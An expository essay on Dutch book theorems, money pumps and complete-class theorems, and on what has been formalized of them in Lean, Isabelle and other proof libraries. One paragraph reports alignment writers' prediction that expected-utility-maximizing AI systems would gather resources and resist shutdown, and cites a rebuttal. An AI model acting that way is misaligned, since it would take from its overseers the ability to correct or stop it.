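# Dutch books, money pumps and complete-class theorems in proof libraries

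## The three coherence arguments and what a proof assistant checks

A coherence argument is meant to show that an agent that breaks some rule of belief or preference exposes itself to an avoidable loss. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program, as long as it has beliefs, preferences or a policy for acting on data. Frank Ramsey sketched such an argument in a 1926 paper on why degrees of belief should behave like probabilities, and Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea independently. Other writers made similar arguments about preferences, and in the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a related theorem about rules for making decisions from data. Much of this is mathematics, so it is well suited to a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically, but some of it isn't, and the two parts are easy to confuse.

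### Bets, trades and decision rules

Suppose an agent's credence (its numerical degree of belief) that it will rain tomorrow is 0.6, and its credence that it will not rain is also 0.6. The usual assumption is that the agent will both buy and sell a bet paying 1 if a proposition is true and 0 otherwise, at a price equal to its credence in that proposition. A bookmaker sells the agent both bets for a total of 1.2. Exactly one of them pays 1, so the agent loses 0.2 whether or not it rains. If both credences are 0.4, the bookmaker instead buys both bets from the agent for a total of 0.8 and collects 1, so the agent again loses 0.2. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's prices but together lose the agent money in every possible case.

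The rules are the axioms of probability. No credence is negative, a certain truth gets credence 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. Hájek's handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how an agent that violates any of these rules can be made to lose money. An agent with a negative price for a bet will pay somebody to take it away, even though holding the bet could never have lost money. An agent that prices a certain truth at 0.9 will sell a bet on it for 0.9 and then have to pay out 1. If P and Q cannot both be true and the agent's price for "P or Q" is higher than its prices for P and Q combined, it will buy the bet on "P or Q", sell the other two, and lose the difference immediately. The three bets then cancel out whatever happens.

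A money pump uses preferences instead. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a new professor in a dean's office in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because the extra prestige is worth a $500 lower salary, but prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the prestige. The professor starts with A, bribes the dean with $20 to swap it for C, then pays another $20 to swap C for B and a third $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

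The story is not yet a good argument, because a professor who knew the dean's whole plan could stop at C. Taking B would lead to buying A back, and the professor prefers C to A with three bribes paid. Gustafsson accepts this, and by his definition a money-pump argument must show that otherwise rational agents who break the rule would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they faced. He designs other sequences of offers that are meant to work against agents with foresight too.

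His target is larger than cycles. Expected utility theory holds that an agent's preferences among risky options follow the probability-weighted average of some numerical utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
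- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them as it was.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

Gustafsson thinks he has compelling money pumps for the first three, and for continuity something that falls just short of one.

Complete-class theorems come from statistics. Suppose an inspector must pass or reject a machine part that is either sound or faulty. A test gives the right reading 80% of the time, whether the part is sound or faulty. The loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. A decision rule specifies what the inspector does after each reading, and its risk function gives its expected loss in each state of the world. The prior in the last column is the probability of a fault before the test.

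| Decision rule | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty | Priors at which no rule has lower average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 0 | 1 | 0.2 or less |
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 0.2 | from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always reject | 1 | 0 | 0.8 or more |
| Ignore the test and toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

In both states, following the test beats tossing a coin, so it dominates the coin. Nothing dominates the first three rules, so they are admissible. They are also the rules in the table that are best on average for some prior, which statisticians call Bayes rules. Wald's theorem generalizes this match between admissible rules and Bayes rules. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2017) states that, with finitely many states of the world, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for a prior that gives every state positive probability. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their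 Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives a weaker version: every Bayes rule for such a prior is admissible, and every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior, which may give some states probability zero. Rougier's version holds when there are finitely many rules to randomize among, as with the inspector, but not in general. With infinitely many states, even the weaker version can fail.

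Complete-class theorems are named after the complete class, a set of rules such that every rule outside it is dominated by one inside it. Wald showed in 1947 that the Bayes rules form such a class in many cases, according to *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021). Rougier warns students not to infer that every admissible rule beats every inadmissible one. For example, the coin-flip rule is inadmissible, but it does better on a faulty part than the admissible rule "always pass".

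A Dutch book theorem constrains credences, and a money pump, if it works, constrains preferences. A complete-class theorem constrains decision rules, but only after someone has supplied the loss and the data model. It doesn't determine which losses to care about. If the inspector decides that missing a fault is ten times as bad as scrapping a sound part, the table changes and the theorem still applies.

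Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, care about these arguments because they seem to allow predictions about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues that an advanced AI should reason with something like probabilities and utilities because an agent whose behavior does not fit that description is following a strategy that another available strategy beats. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro's earlier work with inspiring the argument that highly capable AI systems will behave as if maximizing expected utility. Writers who accept that conclusion often predict that such systems will gather resources and resist being shut down. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem establishes what the argument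 needs.

### Dutch books do not justify the axioms of expected utility

Dutch book theorems do not justify the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, although people often claim that they do, perhaps with an exception for continuity. The professor, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is a counterexample. If the professor's credences are 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and the rest are also coherent, no bookmaker can make a Dutch book at those prices. Conversely, the agent in the rain example can always prefer more money to less and still pay 1.2 for a certain 1. Thornley concludes that Dutch book arguments put no constraints on preferences.

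People understandably confuse Dutch books with money pumps. Hájek presents both as close relatives of arbitrage, the economist's term for a risk-free profit, and people call both "exploitation". One could even call a Dutch book a special money pump in which all the trades are bets. That wording would be harmless as long as nobody used it to apply a conclusion about credences to preferences.

The Dutch book argument assumes something about the agent's preferences: that it values a package of bets at the sum of what it would pay for each one. Philosophers call this the package principle. Hájek's counterexample is a traveler short of a bus fare. Neither of two small bets pays enough for the ticket, but the two together do, so the traveler values the pair at more than the sum of the bets' separate values. Writing the package principle into a formal definition assumes it without proving it.

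The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has the opposite gap, since it links four axioms to an expected-utility representation, but the axioms don't involve trades, exploitation or loss. Neither theorem supports the inference from avoiding sure loss to maximizing expected utility. Wald's theorem comes closest to supporting it, since it involves both dominated rules and averages, but Thornley points out that it starts from complete and transitive preferences. The loss function already contains these preferences, because it assigns a number to every action in every state and so ranks all of those pairs.

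### The theorem, its converse and the argument

Even when discussing only credences, people use "Dutch book" in naming a definition, two theorems and an argument. By definition, a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses in every case. The Dutch book theorem is that if an agent's prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, is that if the prices obey the axioms, no such set exists. The conclusion of the Dutch book argument is that an agent whose credences break the axioms is irrational.

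Hájek lays out the argument in four premises: (1) the agent's credences match its betting prices; (2) prices that break the axioms allow a Dutch book; (3) an agent whose prices allow a Dutch book is open to a sure loss; and (4) an agent open to a sure loss is irrational. Only the second is a theorem. The others are claims about how belief relates to betting and what rationality demands, and philosophers have attacked each of them. For instance, the agent might turn down every bet or live where there are no cunning bookmakers. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) notes that a similar version with three premises is valid and that its middle premise is a theorem, so if the argument fails, one of the other two premises must be false. A machine-checked proof of the theorem would not settle that dispute.

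Writers often leave out the converse. Without it, Hájek complains, the argument has a gaping loophole, because everybody might be open to a Dutch book, including agents whose credences obey the axioms. Similarly, anyone who violates the axioms will eventually die, but that is no reason to obey them, since those who obey them die too.

The converse has a short proof in the rain example. Suppose the prices are 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, and the agent buys *s* units of the first bet and *t* units of the second, with negative numbers for selling. If it rains, the agent's net gain is 0.4(*s* − *t*). If it stays dry, the net gain is 0.6(*t* − *s*). These have opposite signs or are both zero, so no choice of *s* and *t* makes the agent lose in both cases. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a single geometric proof of the general theorem and its converse.

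Both results depend on the exact definitions. Vineberg's encyclopedia entry *Dutch Book Arguments* (2022) shows that the converse can fail if the second axiom requires credence 1 only for truths of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The sentence "if *b* is red, then something is red" is certainly true, but propositional logic cannot prove it. An agent could therefore price a bet on it at 0.9, obey every axiom as written, and lose for sure by selling the bet.

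As Thornley insists, the conclusions of money-pump arguments, as usually stated, are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. But an author can write those assumptions in as hypotheses, and the resulting conditional can be a theorem: if an agent has these cyclic preferences and predicts its later choices in this way, then it pays for A in this sequence of offers. Such a theorem would not establish whether any real agent satisfies the hypotheses, or whether paying for A shows that the agent's preferences are irrational.

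### What the kernel checks

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants. The user writes a formal statement, which consists of a theorem's definitions, hypotheses and conclusion in the assistant's own language, and then supplies a proof. Most people build the proof with tactics, which are commands that carry out a step such as splitting a problem into cases, instead of writing it out in full detail. In Lean, the tactics assemble a complete object called a proof term, and a small program called the kernel checks that the term proves the statement. *The Lean Language Reference* says that the kernel does nothing else, and the Rocq Prover's *Core language* chapter describes the same division of work in Rocq. Tactics are large, complicated programs that may contain bugs, but the kernel should reject any faulty proof term they build. Isabelle has similar protection because its tactics can produce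 a theorem only by applying the kernel's own rules of inference, so by default there is no finished proof term to check afterwards.

Authors import a proof library, a maintained collection of definitions and theorems that the assistant has already checked. The main one for Lean is mathlib. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes an independently written checker that can verify all of mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's official kernel. A second checker guards against mistakes in the official kernel, but not against a theorem that means something other than its author thinks.

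Lean's developers also tell readers, in their guide to validating a Lean proof, to separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks the proof, but a person has to read the definitions to determine what the statement means.

Suppose an author formalizing the Dutch book theorem forgets to require, in the definition of a Dutch book, that the bets be at the agent's own prices. Any set of bets that loses in every case then counts, including a single bet that costs 2 and never pays more than 1, so every agent has a Dutch book. The formal statement still reads "if the prices break the axioms, there is a Dutch book", and the kernel correctly accepts a proof of a line or two. Someone who saw only the theorem's name and a successful check would have no reason to suspect a mistake. An attempt to prove the converse would fail immediately, because agents whose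 prices satisfy the axioms would have Dutch books too.

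## Finding out what has already been formalized

Anyone who wants to formalize one of the three arguments should first check whether someone already has. Theorems in proof libraries rarely carry the names philosophers use, so a search for "Dutch book" may find nothing even if the theorem is there. A familiar name can also belong to a different theorem, which makes it just as easy to conclude wrongly that the argument has been formalized.

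### Search for the mathematics as well as the name

A search for de Finetti in Lean brings up a development of more than 42,000 lines containing three proofs of a famous theorem of his, different from the Dutch book theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if reordering an infinite sequence of observations never changes their joint probabilities, they behave like independent draws from some unknown distribution. The Dutch book theorem is also called the "coherence theorem", but in mathlib "coherence" is mostly a term from category theory, a branch of abstract algebra.

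Searching by a theorem's mathematical content works better than searching by its name. A Dutch book is a form of arbitrage in which the agent's prices are the market prices, so useful search terms include "arbitrage", "no sure loss" and "asset pricing". Searching for the tools used in the proof also helps. The main one is the separation theorem, by which a hyperplane can separate a closed convex set from a point outside it. Mathlib's versions are named after Hahn and Banach, so a search for "separating hyperplane" can miss them. "Cone separation", "Farkas' lemma" and "linear programming duality" lead to closely related results.

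For complete-class theorems, useful search terms are "risk", "Bayes risk", "minimax" and "saddle point", which is a pair of strategies in a two-player game where neither player gains by switching alone. Money pumps are the hardest to search for because no single theorem has a standard name. Possible search terms include "acyclic preference", "decision tree", "dynamic consistency" and "backward induction", which means solving a sequence of choices from last to first.

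Lean has several search tools. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that helps authors turn their papers into Lean proofs. The system's agent searches for existing results by keyword and with two search engines, Loogle and LeanSearch. Loogle finds theorems that contain given definitions or match a given pattern, so it is useful to someone who can guess what the formal statement looks like. LeanSearch accepts a description in ordinary language.

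After finding a candidate, it helps to read the formal statement itself, because project pages often mix results with plans. For instance, *Mathematical finance, formally verified*, the page of a Lean package outside mathlib, reports 348 theorems and lists the fundamental theorem of asset pricing among the project's goals. Only the source files show which version of that theorem, if any, the project has proved so far.

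The next step is to read the hypotheses, because a complete proof may show only that the desired result follows from something nobody has proved. Sometimes this is clear from a project's title, as with "A Conditional Sieve Criterion for Twin Primes via Krafft Geometry", but often it isn't. When a paper cites a result without proving it, *PaperFormalizer* usually enters that result in the Lean code as an explicit assumption and lists it in a report. Someone who reads the theorem without the report could easily miss how much it assumes.

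The last check is to run Lean's command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a proof depends on. Most of mathlib uses only three standard ones. If a proof has a gap filled with the placeholder `sorry`, that also appears in the list. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) describes a Lean development on utility theory that keeps files of these commands for its main theorems, so that a later change cannot add an axiom unnoticed. The command doesn't list a theorem's hypotheses, so those still have to be read separately.

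### Where to look

Mathlib is one integrated library, and its reviewers want general results that fit with the rest. A Dutch book theorem might therefore never get in, even if someone has a good proof of it. Mathlib is more likely to contain the tools for proving such a theorem.

Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs is a good place to look for economics. It accepts separate entries on particular subjects, and its editors keep them working as Isabelle changes. Its entry on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem builds on an older one about the first welfare theorem, which concerns the efficiency of competitive markets.

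Rocq's results are spread over many packages, so searching only its standard library covers little. HOL4 and HOL Light, which are related to Isabelle, distribute much of their mathematics with their source code. The Mizar Mathematical Library is a collection of articles in Mizar's own language, and Metamath's main database, set.mm, is a single large text file. Plain text search works on the HOL4, HOL Light, Mizar and Metamath libraries if the searcher guesses the right words.

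Several newer archives collect Lean proofs that mathlib doesn't have. *Lean Pool* (Ilin 2026) describes an archive that AI agents expand and maintain. In September 2026 it held 211 completed projects, of which 70 had human-written proofs, 102 had AI-written proofs and 39 had a mixture. The archive rejects proofs that contain `sorry` or use axioms beyond the standard three. Its search engine, Octo, finds declarations by meaning, and each project has a card that gives its sources and main results in ordinary language. Ilin compares the archive with Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write by following human plans, and the Palomar Registry, which records checked versions of proofs that stay in their authors' repositories. There are also specialized libraries, such as StatLean for statistics, where a complete-class theorem would naturally belong.

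None of these places contains much decision theory. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* observes that formalized economics has mostly covered social choice, matching, allocation and mechanism design. Those fields study how groups make decisions or divide things up, whereas coherence arguments are about a single agent.

### What exists as of December 2026

The closest result to a Dutch book theorem in Lean comes from finance. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) proves that a market is free of arbitrage exactly when it has an equivalent martingale measure. This is a probability distribution that assigns probability zero to the same events as the original one and makes each asset's price today equal to its expected later value, after adjusting for interest. The paper covers markets with finitely many states and periods,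 and two kinds of one-period market. If the assets are bets paying 1 or 0, their expected values are probabilities, so the theorem is very close to the Dutch book theorem about an agent's prices. Matthew Doty's Isabelle entry on probability inequalities is also closely related.

Mathlib has files on risk and minimax but apparently no complete-class theorem matching admissible rules with Bayes rules. Lean Pool's September list includes useful projects on finitely generated cones, linear programming duality and the existence of Nash equilibria. None of its 211 titles mentions Dutch books, money pumps or complete classes.

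| Argument, as of 5 December 2026 | Proved | Close relative proved | Ingredients only | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch book theorem | – | Asset-pricing theorem in Lean (Coelho); Doty's Isabelle entry | – | – |
| Money pumps | – | – | – | No theorem about an agent that pays through a sequence of choices |
| Complete-class theorems | – | – | Risk and minimax in mathlib; cones and duality in Lean Pool | – |

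The first row was searched most thoroughly, because a second round of searches in late 2026 specifically targeted Dutch books and utility theorems. The other two rows rest on one earlier search and on Lean Pool's September titles. The second round did not recheck Rocq, HOL4, HOL Light, Mizar, Metamath, StatLean, or the rest of mathlib and the Archive of Formal Proofs. I think the money-pump row is the most likely to change, since a development on sequential games could contain decision trees, preferences and backward induction without using the phrase "money pump".

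### How much a failed search shows

The more likely a search is to find an existing proof, the more strongly a failed search suggests that there isn't one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a public money-pump proof exists. If the search would find such a proof 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would find one only a third of the time, the chance falls only to about 14%. This is why a quick keyword search that finds nothing shouldn't change anybody's mind very much.

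One way to test a search is to try it on a result that is known to exist. If a search misses the known relatives of a theorem, its failure to find the theorem itself is only weak evidence that nobody has formalized it. For example, the title of Coelho's paper contains neither "Dutch book" nor "coherence", so a title search for those phrases would miss the closest Lean result, though a search for "asset pricing" would find it.

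Even a good search goes out of date quickly. Lean Pool's *lean-pool* page later gave the collection's size as 406 projects and 14.9 million lines, so the September titles cover only about half of it. Other proofs may not be public, because authors who use *PaperFormalizer* keep their Lean code in a personal project and choose whether to share it.

A statement that no Lean proof of a theorem has been announced can go out of date within weeks. Lean Pool's September list includes Fermat's Last Theorem only for regular primes, a special class of exponents. But according to the history kept by Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of the full theorem that same month. A money-pump theorem for a fixed model of choice would be far easier to prove, so if it really is missing, the most likely reason is that nobody has cared enough to choose a model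 and state the theorem.

The searches so far found no money-pump theorem, but they covered only certain libraries, with certain words and on a certain date. They don't support the much stronger claim that nobody has formalized a money pump.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Isabelle

The representation theorem for expected utility, however, is easy to find. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) is the current version of an Isabelle entry first published in 2018. It starts with a finite, nonempty set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over those outcomes, and mixing lotteries *p* and *q* with weight α means running *p* with probability α and *q* otherwise. The agent's preferences are a relation between lotteries, written here as *p* ≽ *q* for "*p* is at least as good as *q*".

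The entry encodes the four axioms as three conditions:

- Rational preference: ≽ is both transitive and complete. The entry imports this single condition from the one on the first welfare theorem.
- Independence: for all lotteries *p*, *q* and *r*, and every α above 0 and up to 1, *p* ≽ *q* exactly when the mixture of *p* and *r* with weight α is at least as good as the mixture of *q* and *r* with weight α.
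- Continuity: whenever *p* ≽ *q* and *q* ≽ *r*, there is an α from 0 to 1 at which the agent is indifferent between *q* and the mixture of *p* and *r*.

The theorem is that the three conditions all hold if and only if there is a function *u* from outcomes to real numbers such that *p* ≽ *q* exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high under *p* as under *q*.

The hard direction of the proof constructs *u*. Because there are finitely many outcomes and the agent can rank them all, one is best and one is worst. If the agent prefers the best to the worst, independence implies that it prefers mixtures of the two with more weight on the best. With continuity, it follows that the agent is indifferent between each lottery and exactly one such mixture, and the weight on the best outcome in that mixture becomes the lottery's utility. For example, suppose tea is best, water is worst, and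 the agent is indifferent between coffee and a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. Then tea has utility 1, water 0 and coffee 0.7.

The rest of the proof shows that the utility of a mixture of lotteries is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. For example, an even mixture of lotteries with utilities 0.7 and 0.2 must have utility 0.45. Repeating this argument over all the outcomes shows that the utility of any lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes. If the agent is indifferent between the best and worst outcomes, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and the proof gives every lottery utility 1.

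Formalizing the proof revealed small steps that textbooks skip. For example, the independence condition puts the shared lottery *r* on the right of both mixtures, but the proof also needs a version for indifference with *r* on the left. Parsert and Kaliszyk remark that they never saw this lemma in the literature and that it was less trivial than it looks.

### The Lean version and its continuity axiom

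A Lean 4 version followed in 2025. It also assumes finitely many outcomes, and it puts a preference relation and its axioms into one structure. Completeness and transitivity are separate fields, so applying the theorem to an agent requires first proving that the agent's preferences have both properties. Independence is also split into two fields, one for strict preference and one for indifference, and the accompanying paper shows that together they are equivalent to the usual axiom. It also proves that the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and scale, which the main Isabelle theorem does not state.

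The continuity axiom in the Lean version is wrong, at least as the paper prints it. Under the printed axiom, if *p* ≽ *q*, *q* ≽ *r* and *p* ≻ *r* (the agent strictly prefers *p* to *r*), then some mixture of *p* and *r* is strictly better than *q* and another is strictly worse, with both weights strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose that *p* and *q* are both $10 for certain, *r* is nothing, and the agent prefers the $10. All three conditions hold, so there must be a gamble between $10 and nothing that the agent strictly prefers to $10. But independence implies that every such gamble is worse than $10. So only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all the axioms.

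For agents who are indifferent between all outcomes, the existence theorem is trivially true, because any constant utility function represents their preferences. An expected-utility maximizer who prefers some outcomes to others violates the continuity axiom as printed. The proof can still pass the kernel's check, because the theorem follows from its hypotheses. The paper describes its version of continuity as more precise than the classical one.

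The usual version of this axiom avoids the problem by requiring the strict preferences *p* ≻ *q* and *q* ≻ *r*. The Isabelle axiom avoids it too, because the weight can be 1 when *q* is the same as *p*. The repair should be fairly easy, but anyone planning to use the Lean code should check whether the repository contains the same condition.

The paper also claims machine-checked guarantees for AI systems that learn from human preferences. The main statement there is that a reward model that fits suitable preference data has complete and transitive preferences. The code declares this with Lean's `axiom` command, so Lean accepts it without proof. Running `#print axioms` on any theorem that used it would reveal the assumption.

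### The premises are still premises

In both Isabelle and Lean, the user has to assume or prove that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The Isabelle theorem also states that having a utility function implies the axioms, but that doesn't give an agent any reason to have one.

The theorem implies that no utility function represents the professor's cyclic preferences, but it doesn't imply that the dean will collect any bribes. An agent with a preferential gap neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Its preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them either, but the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent will ever lose anything as a result.

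Someone who cites the formalized theorem to predict that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility has a checked proof that the axioms imply a utility function. They would also need a money-pump argument to show that avoiding losses requires satisfying the axioms, and no formal version of that argument has turned up.

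## Stating and proving the Dutch book theorem for bets made at one time

The Dutch book theorem should be the easiest of the three coherence results to formalize completely. The agent makes all its bets at once, so nobody has to model how it chooses over time, and the proof is about a page of geometry. The difficulty is in choosing the definitions, because several reasonable choices lead to different theorems, and the closest formal results use different definitions from the textbooks.

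### The theorem for finitely many propositions

*De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) translates de Finetti's 1931 definition, under which an individual is coherent if no choice of stakes on the events they have priced makes a Dutch book.

To put this mathematically, list the propositions A₁ to Aₙ and the agent's prices *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. Each possible case makes each proposition true or false, which gives a truth vector *v* of *n* ones and zeros. If the agent buys *s*ᵢ units of the bet on Aᵢ, with negative numbers for selling, its net gain in that case is

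*s*₁(*v*₁ − *q*₁) + … + *s*ₙ(*v*ₙ − *q*ₙ),

or *s* · (*v* − *q*) for short. The theorem is that exactly one of these holds:

- Some probability distribution over the possible cases gives every Aᵢ a probability equal to its price.
- Some stakes *s* make *s* · (*v* − *q*) negative in every possible case.

In the first case the prices extend to a finitely additive probability, because the distribution also fixes a probability for every proposition built from the A's with "and", "or" and "not". The problem is finite even if there are infinitely many possible worlds, because *n* propositions have at most 2ⁿ truth vectors.

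This also covers prices that don't visibly break an axiom. Suppose an agent prices A at 0.6, B at 0.6 and "A and B" at 0.1, and prices nothing else. No price is negative, none of the three propositions is certain, and no two of them exclude each other, so the prices don't directly violate any axiom. But any probability with these values would have to assign 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to "A or B". In the Dutch book, the agent buys a bet on A and a bet on B and sells a bet on "A and B", paying 1.1 net. The agent gets back 1 if at least one of A and B is true and nothing otherwise, so it loses at least 0.1.

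If the agent prices every sentence of a finite language, the theorem can be proved without geometry. Negri (2018), in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*, writes down losing stakes for each kind of violation. The main kind involves four bets. If the prices of "α or β" and "α and β" add up to more than the separate prices of α and β, the agent buys the first pair and sells the second. Whichever of α and β are true, the two pairs contain the same number of true sentences, so the payouts cancel and the agent loses the difference in price. If the first pair is cheaper, the agent does the reverse. This method doesn't work for the agent above, who has no price for "A or B".

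An author could state the general theorem in Lean like this:

```lean
theorem dutch_book {W I : Type*} [Fintype W] [Fintype I]
    (v : W → I → ℝ) (q : I → ℝ) :
    (∃ p : W → ℝ, (∀ w, 0 ≤ p w) ∧ ∑ w, p w = 1 ∧
        ∀ i, ∑ w, p w * v w i = q i) ↔
    ¬ ∃ s : I → ℝ, ∀ w, ∑ i, s i * (v w i - q i) < 0
```

`W` is the set of possible cases, `I` is the set of propositions, and `v w i` is 1 if proposition `i` is true in case `w` and 0 if it is false. The statement doesn't require these values to be 0 or 1, because the proof never uses that. If `W` is empty, no probability exists and every choice of stakes loses "in every case", so both sides are false and the statement still holds.

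### Separating the prices from the possible cases

If we weight each truth vector by the probability that a distribution over the cases gives to its case, the weighted average is the list of probabilities that the distribution gives to A₁ to Aₙ. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the truth vectors, a segment, polygon or higher-dimensional solid with the truth vectors at its corners. So the prices extend to a probability exactly when *q* lies in the hull.

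Suppose *q* lies outside it. Because the hull is closed and convex, it contains a point *m* nearest to *q*. Let the stakes be *s* = *q* − *m*. No truth vector *v* can lie further than *m* in the direction of *s*, because then a small step from *m* toward *v* would stay in the hull and end closer to *q*. In symbols, *s* · (*v* − *m*) ≤ 0. The agent's net gain is therefore

*s* · (*v* − *q*) = *s* · (*v* − *m*) − *s* · (*q* − *m*) ≤ −|*s*|².

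With these stakes the agent loses at least the squared distance from its prices to the hull, whatever happens. The argument proves the separation theorem directly for this case, since the hyperplane through *m* perpendicular to *s* has *q* on one side and the whole hull on the other.

For the converse, suppose *q* is a weighted average of the truth vectors. Averaging the net gain *s* · (*v* − *q*) with the same weights gives *s* · (*q* − *q*) = 0. Numbers with an average of zero can't all be negative, so no stakes make the agent lose in every case.

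In the rain example, the two truth vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hull is the segment between them. The prices (0.6, 0.6) lie off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The stakes are (0.1, 0.1), so the agent buys a tenth of each bet. It pays 0.12, gets back 0.1 and loses 0.02, which is the squared distance from the prices to the segment. Multiplying the stakes by ten gives the original Dutch book with its loss of 0.2. If both prices are 0.4, the same calculation gives stakes of (−0.1, −0.1), so the agent sells both bets.

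### What the definitions have to settle

The theorem above rules out a sure loss. Negri also defines a weak Dutch book, a set of bets on which the agent can lose but never gain. An agent whose price for rain is 0 will sell a bet on rain for nothing. If rain is possible, that sale is a weak Dutch book, but it isn't a Dutch book, because the agent loses nothing if it doesn't rain.

A third notion matters once bets can pay infinitely many different amounts. Suppose an agent pays 1 for a ticket that returns 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* may turn out to be any positive whole number. The agent loses 1/*k*, which is always positive but can be arbitrarily small. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) reserves the term strong Dutch book for losses that always exceed some fixed positive amount. With finitely many bets that pay 1 or 0, the distinction disappears because a sure loss can take only finitely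 many values, the smallest of which is positive.

The theorem holds whether stakes are real numbers or whole numbers, as long as the agent can make the same bet more than once. If there are finitely many possible losses, a small enough change in the stakes leaves them all losses, so an author can replace real stakes with nearby fractions and then multiply by a common denominator to get whole numbers. Repetition is sometimes necessary. Let M be "at least two of A, B and C are true" and let P be "an odd number of A, B and C are true". Then A + B + C always equals 2M + P, if a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. An agent that prices M at 0.4 and the other four propositions at 0.5 can buy A, B and C for 1.5, sell two bets on M and one on P for 1.3, and lose 0.2 for certain. Every Dutch book made of one-unit bets at these prices repeats at least one bet. So the theorem becomes false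 if an author defines a Dutch book as a set of distinct one-unit bets instead of a list, which would allow repeats.

Real agents often have one price for buying and another for selling, even when their credences are coherent. Take an agent with a wealth of 1 that values money by its square root and has a credence of 0.5 in rain. If it pays 0.4375 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, it ends with 1.5625 or 0.5625. The square roots are 1.25 and 0.75, which average to 1, the value of not betting, so 0.4375 is the most it will pay. By the same calculation, it won't sell the bet for less than 0.5625. A bookmaker who took 0.4375 as the agent's credence in both rain and no rain would wrongly conclude that the agent breaks the axioms.

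An author can treat the price as the credence by assuming that value is linear in money or by paying out in units of utility. Alternatively, the author can keep separate buying and selling prices and prove the weaker theorem that no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability function gives each proposition a value between its two prices. For this agent, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 all qualify, so the weaker theorem doesn't single out a credence.

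The theorem doesn't need the package principle if it concludes only that certain bets, each acceptable alone, have a negative total. The proof then just adds numbers. The principle is needed to conclude that the agent accepts the losing package, because an agent with 0.6 to spend might be willing to buy either of the two rain bets but unable to buy both. An author can make this assumption explicit by giving the agent a set of acceptable gambles and adding a hypothesis that the sum of two acceptable gambles is acceptable.

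The choice of logic determines which cases count as possible. Extra cases make the hull larger and Dutch books rarer. This explains Vineberg's example about redness, in which propositional logic allows a case where *b* is red and nothing is red. Mundici starts from a Boolean algebra of events rather than from sentences. The possible outcomes are then the maps from events to 0 and 1 that respect "and", "or" and "not".

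The Dutch book theorem has versions for other logics. In Kleene's three-valued logic a sentence can be true, false or neutral, and "A or not A" is neutral whenever A is, so an agent has no reason to price it as a certainty. Negri gives each sentence a pair of numbers, one for truth and one for falsity, which may add up to less than 1. If an event happens when a die shows 2 or 4, fails when it shows 5 and is otherwise neutral, its pair is (1/3, 1/6). Negri proves an analogue of the Dutch book theorem for these pairs. According to *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (2021), Jeff Paris extended the classical theorem to several modal logics and to some paraconsistent logics, which tolerate contradictions.

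A Dutch book argument for countable additivity needs an agent that will accept infinitely many bets at once, because finitely many bets can justify only finite additivity. Countable additivity is the rule that the probability that some event in an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each positive whole number and draws one winner. An agent that prices every ticket at 0 and "some ticket wins" at 1 violates this rule. If the agent sells every ticket at its price, it pays 1 on the winner and loses for certain. If it sells only finitely many, it loses nothing when any of the infinitely many other tickets wins.

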